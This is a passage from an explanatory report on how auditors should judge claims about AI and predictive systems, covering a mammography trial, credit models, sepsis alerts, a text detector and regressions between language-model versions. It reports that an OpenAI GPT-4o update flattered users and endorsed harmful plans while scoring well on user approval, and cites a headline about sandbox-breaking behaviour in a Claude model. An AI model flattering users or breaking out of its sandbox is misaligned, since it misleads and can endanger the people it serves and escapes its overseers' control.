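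The MASAI trial's results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with the AI method to 18% more, so they don't establish a reduction, which was the trial's secondary hypothesis. An auditor can accept the claim the trial was designed to test, that the AI method is unlikely to raise the rate by more than a fifth. *MASAI RCT*, an announcement from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, nevertheless says that the software "contributed to a 12% reduction" in interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* also describes the difference as a reduction.

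The trial had other strengths. The researchers published their plan, charitable and public funders paid for the work without taking part in it, and the main outcome was a harm that matters to patients. The software failed for only 342 women assigned to AI, who had standard reading instead, too few to make the two groups look much more alike. The main limitation is that the results may not apply in other settings. All the women attended one of four sites in southwest Sweden, and the trial used one brand of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, who recalled fewer women for further tests than is common elsewhere.

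The trial also tested only version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* re-scored past examinations and found that version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. Version 2.1 may well be at least as good in practice, but the evidence for it comes from past examinations rather than a trial.

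### Whether every extra cancer found is a benefit

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Detecting one is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient, who may have unnecessary surgery and other treatment. A trial that counts every detected cancer as a success will count these cases as successes too.

The MASAI figures are consistent with some overdiagnosis. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Over the whole period, doctors therefore diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Random assignment had made the two groups similar, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck alone. Some of the 65 were probably cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round, in which case the AI led to earlier treatment for those women. Others may never have needed treatment.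 Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of the 65 were of each kind.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group had no increase in low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and likely to become invasive. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100. The radiologists found about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above in both groups.

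Expert opinion has varied. When the first results came out, two Italian specialists quoted by Springer Medicine said it was important to learn whether the extra in situ cancers reflected overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes the small, invasive cancers in the later results as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That is plausible for many of them, but small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing.

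Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, which is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening caught. If none of the 65 extra cancers would ever have caused harm, removing them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the interval cancer results, which overdiagnosis at screening can't improve, than to the 29% increase in detection.

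### When users prefer the harmful version

In April 2025 OpenAI ran a live experiment whose main measure had a more serious form of this problem. The experiment was an A/B test of a planned update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

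OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that it also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger people's mental health.

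OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. People tend to like agreement and praise, so sycophancy itself can raise a model's user approval score. Judging a new credit model by asking applicants on the day of approval whether they were happy with the decision would have the same flaw.

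An auditor can check for this weakness by asking how the main measure would change if the feared harm occurred. If swap-ins default more often, the default rate rises, so the lender's test would detect it. If radiologists miss more cancers, interval cancers rise. If a model flatters people, user approval may rise, so the test needs another measure, such as independent reviewers' ratings of whether the advice was sound. A short test can also miss harms that develop over weeks of use, whatever it measures.

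### Exposing people to a possible harm

All these experiments expose people to a risk in order to measure it. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 unscored borrowers fell at least three months behind. If they had fallen behind at the same rate as ordinary customers, about 770 would have. The lender gained a reliable test of its models, but the loans may have hurt the finances and credit records of some of the roughly 530 additional people who fell behind.

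Researchers usually defend such experiments by arguing that nobody knows in advance which group will do better. The South African results support this defence, since the applicants who were refused were more likely to lose their jobs and to go hungry. The defence is weaker if the developer already has good reason to think the new cases will turn out badly.

Consent is another difficulty. The South African company didn't tell applicants that chance had affected its decision. An ethics authority waived written consent for the Swedish trial, but the researchers told women about it in their screening invitations and let them opt out, which only 172 did. Asking each person to agree would be more respectful, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, so the results might not apply to the people the system will handle.

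A lender could reduce the risk to borrowers by making smaller loans or by promising not to report defaults to credit bureaus. But either measure could change how many people repay, so the results might not apply to the loans the lender plans to sell. A fund that compensates harmed borrowers afterwards would affect the results less, provided borrowers didn't know about it beforehand, but keeping it from them again raises the question of consent.

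Experiments of this kind are unacceptable for the worst harms. An AI company can't answer a random sample of requests for help with biological weapons to see how many lead to an attack. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as expert grading of the model's answers in a secure setting, so its claim of no added harm should be weaker.

### Releasing a system in stages

Between a small trial and a full launch, a developer can release a system to gradually larger groups and stop if harm exceeds a limit set in advance. If no harm appears at a given stage, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true rate of harm. The last column shows how many people would be harmed on average if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

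| People in the stage | 95% upper limit if nobody is harmed | Average number harmed at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 10 |

A problem that affected 1 person in 10,000 would usually not appear in the first stage but almost certainly would in the third. The developer would learn of it after about 11 people had been harmed, whereas an immediate release to ten million people would harm about 1,000. A problem that affected 1 person in 100 would almost certainly appear in the first stage.

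The protection depends on how strict the stopping rule is and when the developer applies it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety check in the MASAI trial after 80,000 women had enrolled. The lowest acceptable detection rate with AI was 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the actual rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. But standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000 in the same period, so the AI group could have found about 40% fewer cancers than the standard group and still passed. The check also came after three-quarters of the women had joined. It could have detected severe harm, but it was not a sensitive test for moderate harm.

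A lender running the 770-loan test can stop as soon as the 36th borrower defaults, because the new system fails if more than 35 do and further loans can't change that result. If the swap-ins' true default rate were 11%, the lender would stop after about 330 loans and avoid roughly 50 further defaults. A lender that also wants to stop early when the results look good needs a stricter threshold for each check, because checking repeatedly gives the system more chances to pass by luck.

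Stopping rules work only if harm appears before the next stage begins. Borrowers may take a year or more to default, so a lender that makes all 770 loans in the first month would see the harm too late to stop lending. To use a stopping rule, it would have to lend in batches and wait between them, which could delay the new system for years.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add an opt-in test phase. Volunteers can report problems that a numerical measure misses, but they are probably more experienced and less likely to be in distress than the average user. A developer that wants to estimate the rate of harm among all users should therefore choose at random who gets the new system first, and keep another random group on the old system for comparison.

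## Deployed systems observed on new populations

Most systems go into use without a randomised experiment, so much of the evidence about them comes from people who weren't in the developers' tests. In *external validation*, researchers run a finished model on people from another place, a later period or a different group, and compare its predictions with what happened.

Developers usually start with a weaker test, in which they set aside a random part of their data, build the model on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. This held-out test catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not a mistake that runs through the whole data set. Suppose the doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect an infection. A model can learn that an order for the test means infection, and the rule will also hold for the held-out patients,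 because the same doctors ordered their tests. The rule is useless at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

External validation covers only the new sites someone tried, and in lending it still covers only people some lender accepted. Researchers also tend to use old records for it. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial on medical models, points out that such a test can't show whether the model's inputs would have been available at the bedside or whether staff would have used its predictions. Someone has to observe the system in use to find out.

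### Upstart's comparison with a model it built

In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, gave Upstart a "no-action letter". CFPB staff said they did not currently intend to act against the company's model under a law against lending discrimination, and Upstart agreed to report on the model's effects. Two years later the bureau published some of the results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a "traditional" one, at average interest rates 16% lower. It approved people with FICO scores between 620 and 660 about twice as often. The CFPB noted that Upstart had supplied these figures and that the bureau had not replicated the analysis.

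That caveat is easy to omit. The same post reported that Upstart had found no disparities that required further fair-lending analysis, but the American Banker article *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* later attributed this finding to the agency's own tests.

Upstart has repeated the comparison for later years, and the result has varied widely.

| Year of the applications | Extra approvals | Reduction in average interest rate |
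|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27% | 16% |
| 2019 | 44% | 4.79 percentage points |
| 2022, as first published | 44% | 36% |
| 2022, as corrected | 93% | 43% |
| 2023 | 101% | 38% |
| 2024 | 43% | 33% |
| 2025 | 41% | 33% |

Upstart's *2022 Access to Credit Report* (2023) estimated that Upstart's model would approve 44% more people than a traditional model. Eight months later, a footnote in Upstart's *2023 Access to Credit Report* (2024) raised that figure to 93%. The company had found an error in the adjustment meant to make the traditional model lend at a similar level of risk. For every 100 people Upstart's model would approve, the traditional model approved 69 before the correction and 52 after it. The error had made Upstart's product look worse, so the company had no motive to make it. But correcting one adjustment to a hypothetical model changed the headline figure by 49 percentage points, and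 outsiders without the model or the data could hardly have noticed the error.

The gain then fell from 101% to 43% in one year, although Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* (2025) describes the same method. Like the relative gains in Gini, this gain depends on the starting point. Ten extra approvals per 100 applicants are a 100% gain if the traditional model approves 10, but a 40% gain if it approves 25. Upstart's annual reports don't give approval rates, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from a higher starting rate.

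The simulated decisions also come from a newer model than the one that handled most of the applications. For the 2022 comparison, Upstart used a version launched in January 2023.

Upstart trains the traditional model on loans made through its own platform, whose borrowers are a selected group. The model may therefore understate how much credit scores matter among applicants in general. A bank that trained a model with the same seven inputs on its own customers would probably get a different result, and it is hard to predict which model would approve more people.

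An auditor would prefer a comparison with a model that a bank uses. In its 2020 application for a new no-action letter, Upstart reported many more approvals than three large banks at the same loss rates, but it had reconstructed the banks' models itself. Researchers who obtained a model from a large bank found it cruder than Upstart's benchmark, so the benchmark is not weak by that standard. The bank's model would have rejected every borrower with a credit score below 660.

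The choice of benchmark also affects conclusions about race. In 2022 Upstart said that it approved 43% more Black borrowers than traditional models would, while a law firm monitoring the company found that it approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. Both can be true, because only Upstart's figure compares its model with traditional ones.

### How the loans of 2021 and 2022 performed

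Outsiders can see part of Upstart's repayment record. Investors buy many of the loans in pools, and rating agencies forecast how much of each pool's original balance will be lost. According to Upstart, the early pools, formed between June 2017 and September 2019, lost about half of what Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) had predicted.

Later pools did much worse. Morningstar DBRS (2024), another rating agency, had originally forecast a loss of 14.65% on the 2022-1 pool. By February 2024 the pool had already lost 21.11%, with 38% of its balance still outstanding. The agency raised its forecast to 33.75%, 2.3 times the original, and downgraded one class of notes. Three pools from 2021 were also losing more than the agency had first forecast.

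The notes' performance can make the credit model look better than the loan losses do. In August 2025, KBRA (2025) upgraded ten classes of notes backed by Upstart loans and affirmed eleven. In April 2026, KBRA (2026) reported full repayment of all the notes from 2021-4, one of the three pools with higher losses than DBRS had forecast. But each pool has a cushion that absorbs losses before they reach the noteholders, such as interest income or loans worth more than the notes issued against them. Full repayment shows that this cushion was large enough, but it doesn't test the credit model.

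In *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard (2022), attributed the trouble mainly to the economy. Government stimulus had lowered defaults on most types of loan in 2020, and defaults rose again when it ended in late 2021. He argued that the model still separated good borrowers from bad ones and was confident that it had "never been more accurate". Across almost two million loans, default rates among borrowers with similar FICO scores rose steadily with Upstart's own risk grade.

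This defence relies on a distinction between ranking borrowers and predicting how many will default. Suppose a model predicts default rates of 4% for one group and 12% for another, and a downturn doubles both. The actual rates are 8% and 24%. The ranking is as good as before, but a lender that set its interest rates by the predictions has 4 unexpected defaults per 100 loans in the safer group and 12 in the riskier one. Upstart's results fit this pattern. Girouard expected the lower-risk loans that banks had kept to meet their targets in every quarter from 2018 to 2021. For the riskier loans sold to investors, he expected 12 quarterly batches to beat their targets and 5 to fall short. (Those add up to 17, although four years have only 16 quarters.)

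The same pattern would appear if the model had underestimated the risk of its riskiest borrowers for reasons unrelated to the economy. Both explanations can also be true. A model trained on repayments made during a stimulus may overestimate how reliably people repay without it, and then approve too many of them when it ends.

The rating agencies' forecasts can't separate the causes, because the forecasts contain errors. KBRA was too pessimistic about the early pools, and DBRS was too optimistic about 2022-1. Comparing Upstart's loans with similar loans that other lenders made in the same months would be more informative. If losses on those loans also rose to 2.3 times the forecast, the economy would be enough to explain Upstart's losses.

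The most direct test would use Upstart's own records. The company can run both models on every applicant, so it can tell which of its borrowers the traditional model would have declined. These borrowers, the swap-ins, faced the same economy as those both models would have accepted. If defaults among borrowers from 2021 and 2022 exceeded the predictions of Upstart's model by more for the swap-ins than for the others, the model overrated the swap-ins. Upstart's annual reports on access to credit do not include this comparison.

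A lender who relied on "the same level of risk" in early 2022 suffered the losses, whatever their cause. Even if nobody could have forecast the economy, an auditor can widen the range of losses that the claim has to allow for. For this pool, that range would have had to include losses more than twice the forecast.

### *Invisible Primes*

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) is the closest published study of Upstart's swap-ins. The title refers to people with low credit scores and short credit histories who are nevertheless likely to repay. The study uses Upstart's data on personal loans made between April 2019 and March 2020, and the comparison model that Upstart had developed in coordination with CFPB. Carmichael worked for Upstart, though according to the paper, the researchers' agreement with the company protected their independence.

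The traditional model would have rejected about 70% of the people with credit scores below 640 who got a loan from Upstart. *Invisible Primes*, as later published in *Management Science*, reports that Upstart approves 15–30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of the people Upstart funded and the second is a share of the people the traditional model turned away. The second is more useful to an auditor because it shows that Upstart's model also declined at least 70% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, so any good result applies only to the minority that Upstart's model selected.

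Di Maggio and colleagues found that loans to people with low credit scores did not earn Upstart lower returns than other loans. This supports the claim that the extra lending was profitable, but not the claim that these borrowers defaulted as rarely as others.

The researchers used two of Upstart's rules to measure how a loan affected borrowers without a randomized experiment. The company automatically rejected anyone whose debt payments exceeded 50% of income, or who had filed for bankruptcy in the previous 36 months. Someone at 49% is much like someone at 51%, so a difference in how they fare is probably due to the loan. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The people just inside the limits did better, which is good evidence for applicants near those limits but weaker evidence for everyone else.

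The study also describes the swap-outs, who tended to be older, with longer credit histories and less chance of a college degree.

The study's main limitation is that borrowers repaid many of these loans in 2020, when, by Girouard's account, stimulus was holding defaults down. The study therefore can't show how similar swap-ins would have performed in the conditions that hurt the 2021 and 2022 pools.

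### Epic's sepsis model

In medicine, outside researchers tested a developer's claim about a model and later tested the model's successor. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, released the first model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

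The university's account, Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributes the gap to how Epic defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't meaningful to patients or health systems. A larger held-out test with the same definition would only have confirmed Epic's figure.

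In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

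| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

These results are close to Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, so its claim for the second version held up much better. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second beat it on every measure at every site. Comparing the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021 would overstate the improvement, because the first version also scored higher on these patients than it had then.

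The last column of the table qualifies the result. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Hospitals also can't just copy each other's thresholds. Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the cases that Michigan catches with a threshold of 14.

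Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians its scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The 0.89 covers all patients, including the two-thirds who went home from the emergency department, almost none of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under the same definition was only 0.75. A hospital that wants warnings about its inpatients should plan on an AUC of 0.75.

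### How often accuracy falls at new hospitals

A single failed validation may be due to chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and combines results for the five tools where this was possible.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
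|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The tools for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care scored below the ranges Epic had reported. The tool for missed appointments also did worse, but Epic had given no range for it. The end-of-life tool's score fell from 0.89 to 0.76, which removes a third of its advantage over guessing, since guessing would score 0.5.

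Not all of the decline means that a tool works badly on the patients it was built for. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered adults aged 65 and over in general and found 0.82. It is harder to distinguish among seriously ill patients than to tell the ill from the healthy. Results also vary widely between hospitals, and one study of the first sepsis model found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine of them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions.

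The review covers only one company's tools, so it doesn't give a failure rate for medical AI as a whole. As a starting point, if a developer's figure comes only from its own sites, an auditor could expect AUC to drop by anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.15, and ask for a local test before assuming the drop will be small.

### A text detector sold for the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that figure came from tests on academic writing. In its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the FTC alleged that Workado hadn't built the underlying model or tested it on the kind of text its customers work with. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and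 trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Workado also promoted the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, which the students had not used in training.

The students had tested the model on other kinds of writing and published the results. On non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. Anyone who read the full results could have seen that the advertised accuracy didn't apply to this kind of text.

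The FTC's summary is a little too harsh. When it announced the case, the agency put the product's accuracy on general text at 53% and compared it to a coin toss, but 53.2% is only the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If the test contained equal amounts of AI and human writing and both figures come from the same run, the model also correctly cleared about 96% of the human passages, whereas a coin toss would clear half.

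Workado settled, and after public comment the FTC approved a final order that bars the company from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The agency's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) treats the mismatch between academic training text and marketing use as central to the case. An auditor can easily check for this fault with only a description of the test data and a list of what customers submit.

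### When people act on the predictions

When people act on a system's predictions, they can change the outcomes later used to check those predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors treat all 100, which prevents 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. In the records, the model appears to have been right about only 20 of the flagged patients, when it was right about 40. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate this effect in simulations. The more harm a model helps prevent, the less accurate it looks, and a hospital might abandon it for that reason.

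Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (model's effect on the outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowered deterioration by 20 in 1,000 patients, an effect of −0.02, and flagged 10% of patients. The corrected share is therefore 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.1, or 40%. The effect is hard to measure because the analyst has to estimate both how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors use it because of the model. That estimate is sound only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would avoid that assumption, but it may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the tool.

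Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which makes a flagged patient more likely to count as a case. The effect was probably small there, because Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, and the silent test in Boston gave similar accuracy. But an auditor can't assume that responses to a system always bias its measured accuracy in the same direction.

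### Missing comparisons and unrecorded harm

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes. The study of Epic's second version wasn't designed to show whether fewer patients died, and a fall in deaths after its introduction could have come from a mild winter or a new treatment. Automatic cutoffs like Upstart's can provide a comparison group without an experiment, but only for people close to the cutoff. Many systems have no such cutoff, or apply to everyone at once.

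Harms that appear slowly are a problem for auditors even when the records are good. In February 2024, DBRS expected pool 2022-1, which its name suggests was formed two years earlier, to lose a further 12.6% of its original balance. By then, Upstart had launched several new versions of its model. The losses on a version become clear only after the developer has moved on to another, as may also happen with VantageScore 4.0.

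Other harms are never recorded. Because the sepsis definition depends on treatment, a patient whom both the model and the doctors missed doesn't count as a case, so the measured accuracy leaves out the worst failures. A student whom a text detector wrongly accuses may have no way to prove it, and the seller may never hear about it. Few developers commit to looking for such harms. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, cites a finding that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after release. If nobody was looking for a harm, an auditor should treat the absence of reports as missing data.

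## Comparing versions of an AI model case by case

Sheng and Lu (2026) observe in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that people judge each release of an AI model almost entirely by its average accuracy, even though developers can test both versions on the same questions. A higher average doesn't make the new model strictly better, because it can hide questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

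Suppose a test has 1,000 items and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. The new model may have kept all 800 of the old model's correct answers and added 40. Or it may have gained 100 and lost 60:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 100 |

The 60 lost items are negative flips. They make up 7.5% of what used to work. (Some researchers divide by all 1,000 items, which gives 6%, so an auditor should check which rate a developer is quoting.)

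To find out whether the new model's lead could be luck, an analyst can use a paired test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 840 items on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, each of the other 160 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The test compares the actual gap with the gap that chance would usually produce:

z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses) = (100 − 60) / √160 ≈ 3.2

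If the models were equally good, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 tests. An analyst with only the two averages would have to treat them as separate samples and would get a z of about 2.3, which is weaker evidence from the same answers.

McNemar's test shows only that gains outnumber losses. A z of 3.2 is easily high enough for a developer to announce an improvement, but z would have been 6.3 if the new model had gained 40 items and lost none. The auditor therefore also needs the number of losses. Even if there were none, the true loss rate among items like the 800 could still be as high as about 0.4%, by the rule of three.

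### Why lost answers matter to users

Researchers studied this problem before large language models became common. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) considered people who make decisions with a system's advice and learn from experience when to trust it. An update can improve the system but make the person and system perform worse as a team.

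In the example above, suppose the old model's 200 mistakes all involve one kind of case, and its user has learned to check every such case by hand, so no mistakes get through. The new model makes 160 mistakes, but 60 of them are in cases the user no longer checks. The number of mistakes that reach the final decision rises from none to 60, even though the model makes a fifth fewer mistakes overall.

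Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits the user's experience of the old system. In three high-stakes fields, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed retraining with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

The term "negative flip" comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers by researchers at Amazon. Their method trains the new model to agree with the old one, with more weight on the images the old one classified correctly, so that the new model is less likely to copy the old one's mistakes. They reduced negative flips further by using a group of models as the reference. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a later approach that trains the new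 model under an explicit cap on the negative flip rate, which can be zero or a small constant.

An auditor can make such a cap a condition of release, whatever training method the developer used. But a single cap treats all losses alike, and losing a correct warning about a drug interaction is much more serious than losing the answer to a trivia question. A sensible rule would allow a few percent of losses in general and none on a short list of critical items.

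### Regressions between versions of language models

Sheng and Lu tested five updates of open language models for negative flips, which are questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. They used six tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. The new model lost between 2.6% and 55.2% of the old one's correct answers, with a median of about 20%.

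| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old model's correct answers | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 (4.9%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
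| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | HumanEval (programming) | +6.1 | 115 | 12 (10.4%) |

In the first row, a gain of 2.1 points on 3,000 questions is a net gain of about 63 correct answers. Since Qwen3 lost 365, it must have gained about 428. McNemar's test gives a z of 63 / √793, or 2.2, so the improvement is probably real, although Qwen3 lost about six answers for every seven it gained. A test on the two averages alone would give a z of 1.6, which is inconclusive.

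A flip doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has four options per question, and Sheng and Lu found accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. If both models guess, the new one will miss about three-quarters of the questions the old one guessed correctly. The losses on this test ranged from 29% to 47%, but with so much possible guessing, they are weak evidence of what the models can no longer do.

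An auditor can estimate this noise by running the old model twice. Suppose the old model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 of the 1,000 items in the earlier example right. On a second run, it would lose about 25 answers it had got right and gain about 25 others. If the new model also has a 50% chance on each of those items, only about 35 of the 60 losses are real. The answers must be able to vary between runs, for example because the auditor samples them at random or rewords the questions slightly. Sheng and Lu always took each model's most likely next word, so an identical rerun would have shown no flips.

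Noise doesn't seem to explain all the losses. On MMLU-Pro, the old model had been unsure of most of the lost answers, and its confidence separated them from the kept answers with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84. On programming tasks the AUC was only 0.44 to 0.70, so the old model had written many of the lost programs with ordinary confidence. Confidence is a cruder measure for a whole program than for a multiple-choice answer, but an auditor still shouldn't dismiss the losses by assuming the old model's successes were lucky guesses.

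The models in this study had seven to nine billion parameters, came out between late 2023 and early 2025, and answered without a separate reasoning phase. The systems companies now sell are far more capable and may miss fewer of the questions their predecessors got right. Qwen2.5 already answered about nine in ten GSM8K questions correctly, and its successor missed few of those. The percentages are therefore a poor basis for discounting the gains claimed for current models, but the method works for any pair of models an auditor can query.

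Keeping the old model available for risky requests helps only a little. Sheng and Lu used the old model for the 10% of requests that looked most likely to have regressed. In the best of three trials, this repaired 29% of the negative flips (requests the old model got right and the new one got wrong) and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or three of HumanEval's 164 problems. In the other two trials, it changed accuracy by 0.0 and −0.3 points, because the old model also got some of the diverted requests wrong.

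### Refusing less without doing more harm

The same case-by-case comparison applies to harm. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to security, where an updated model can lose resistance to attack on particular inputs even if it is more accurate overall. For AI assistants, the usual claim is that a new model refuses less and is no less safe, and the swap-ins are the requests that it answers but the old model refused.

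Anthropic made a claim of this kind in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

A standard set of harmful prompts may contain almost none of the requests that such a change affects. Suppose users send 100,000 requests. The old model refuses 2,000, and the new one refuses 900 of those, which is 55% fewer. Both models answer the other 98,000, each giving 98 harmful answers. If 5% of the 1,100 newly answered requests also get harmful answers, the total rises by more than half, from 98 to 153.

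Suppose the developer's standard set has 1,000 prompts. Of these, 990 are so plainly harmful that both models refuse them, and the other 10 resemble the swap-ins. At the same 5% rate, those 10 would produce an average of 0.5 harmful answers per run. In most runs of the test, the models would look equally safe.

An auditor should run both models on the same real requests, pick out those that only the new model answers, and have experts grade a random sample of the answers. For example, if there are 1,100 such answers and a sample of 300 contains nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, probably no more than about 11 of the 1,100 are harmful.

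Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 shows why the auditor also needs to know what the developer means to block. Anthropic writes that the model's safeguards are designed to stop the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, and that they block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. It also says that Fable 5.1 will let all users search source code for security flaws. Some of the newly answered requests may therefore have been blocked by mistake before, while others are answered because Anthropic decided to permit them. Better classifiers can justify answering the first group, but answering the second requires an argument that defenders will benefit more than attackers.

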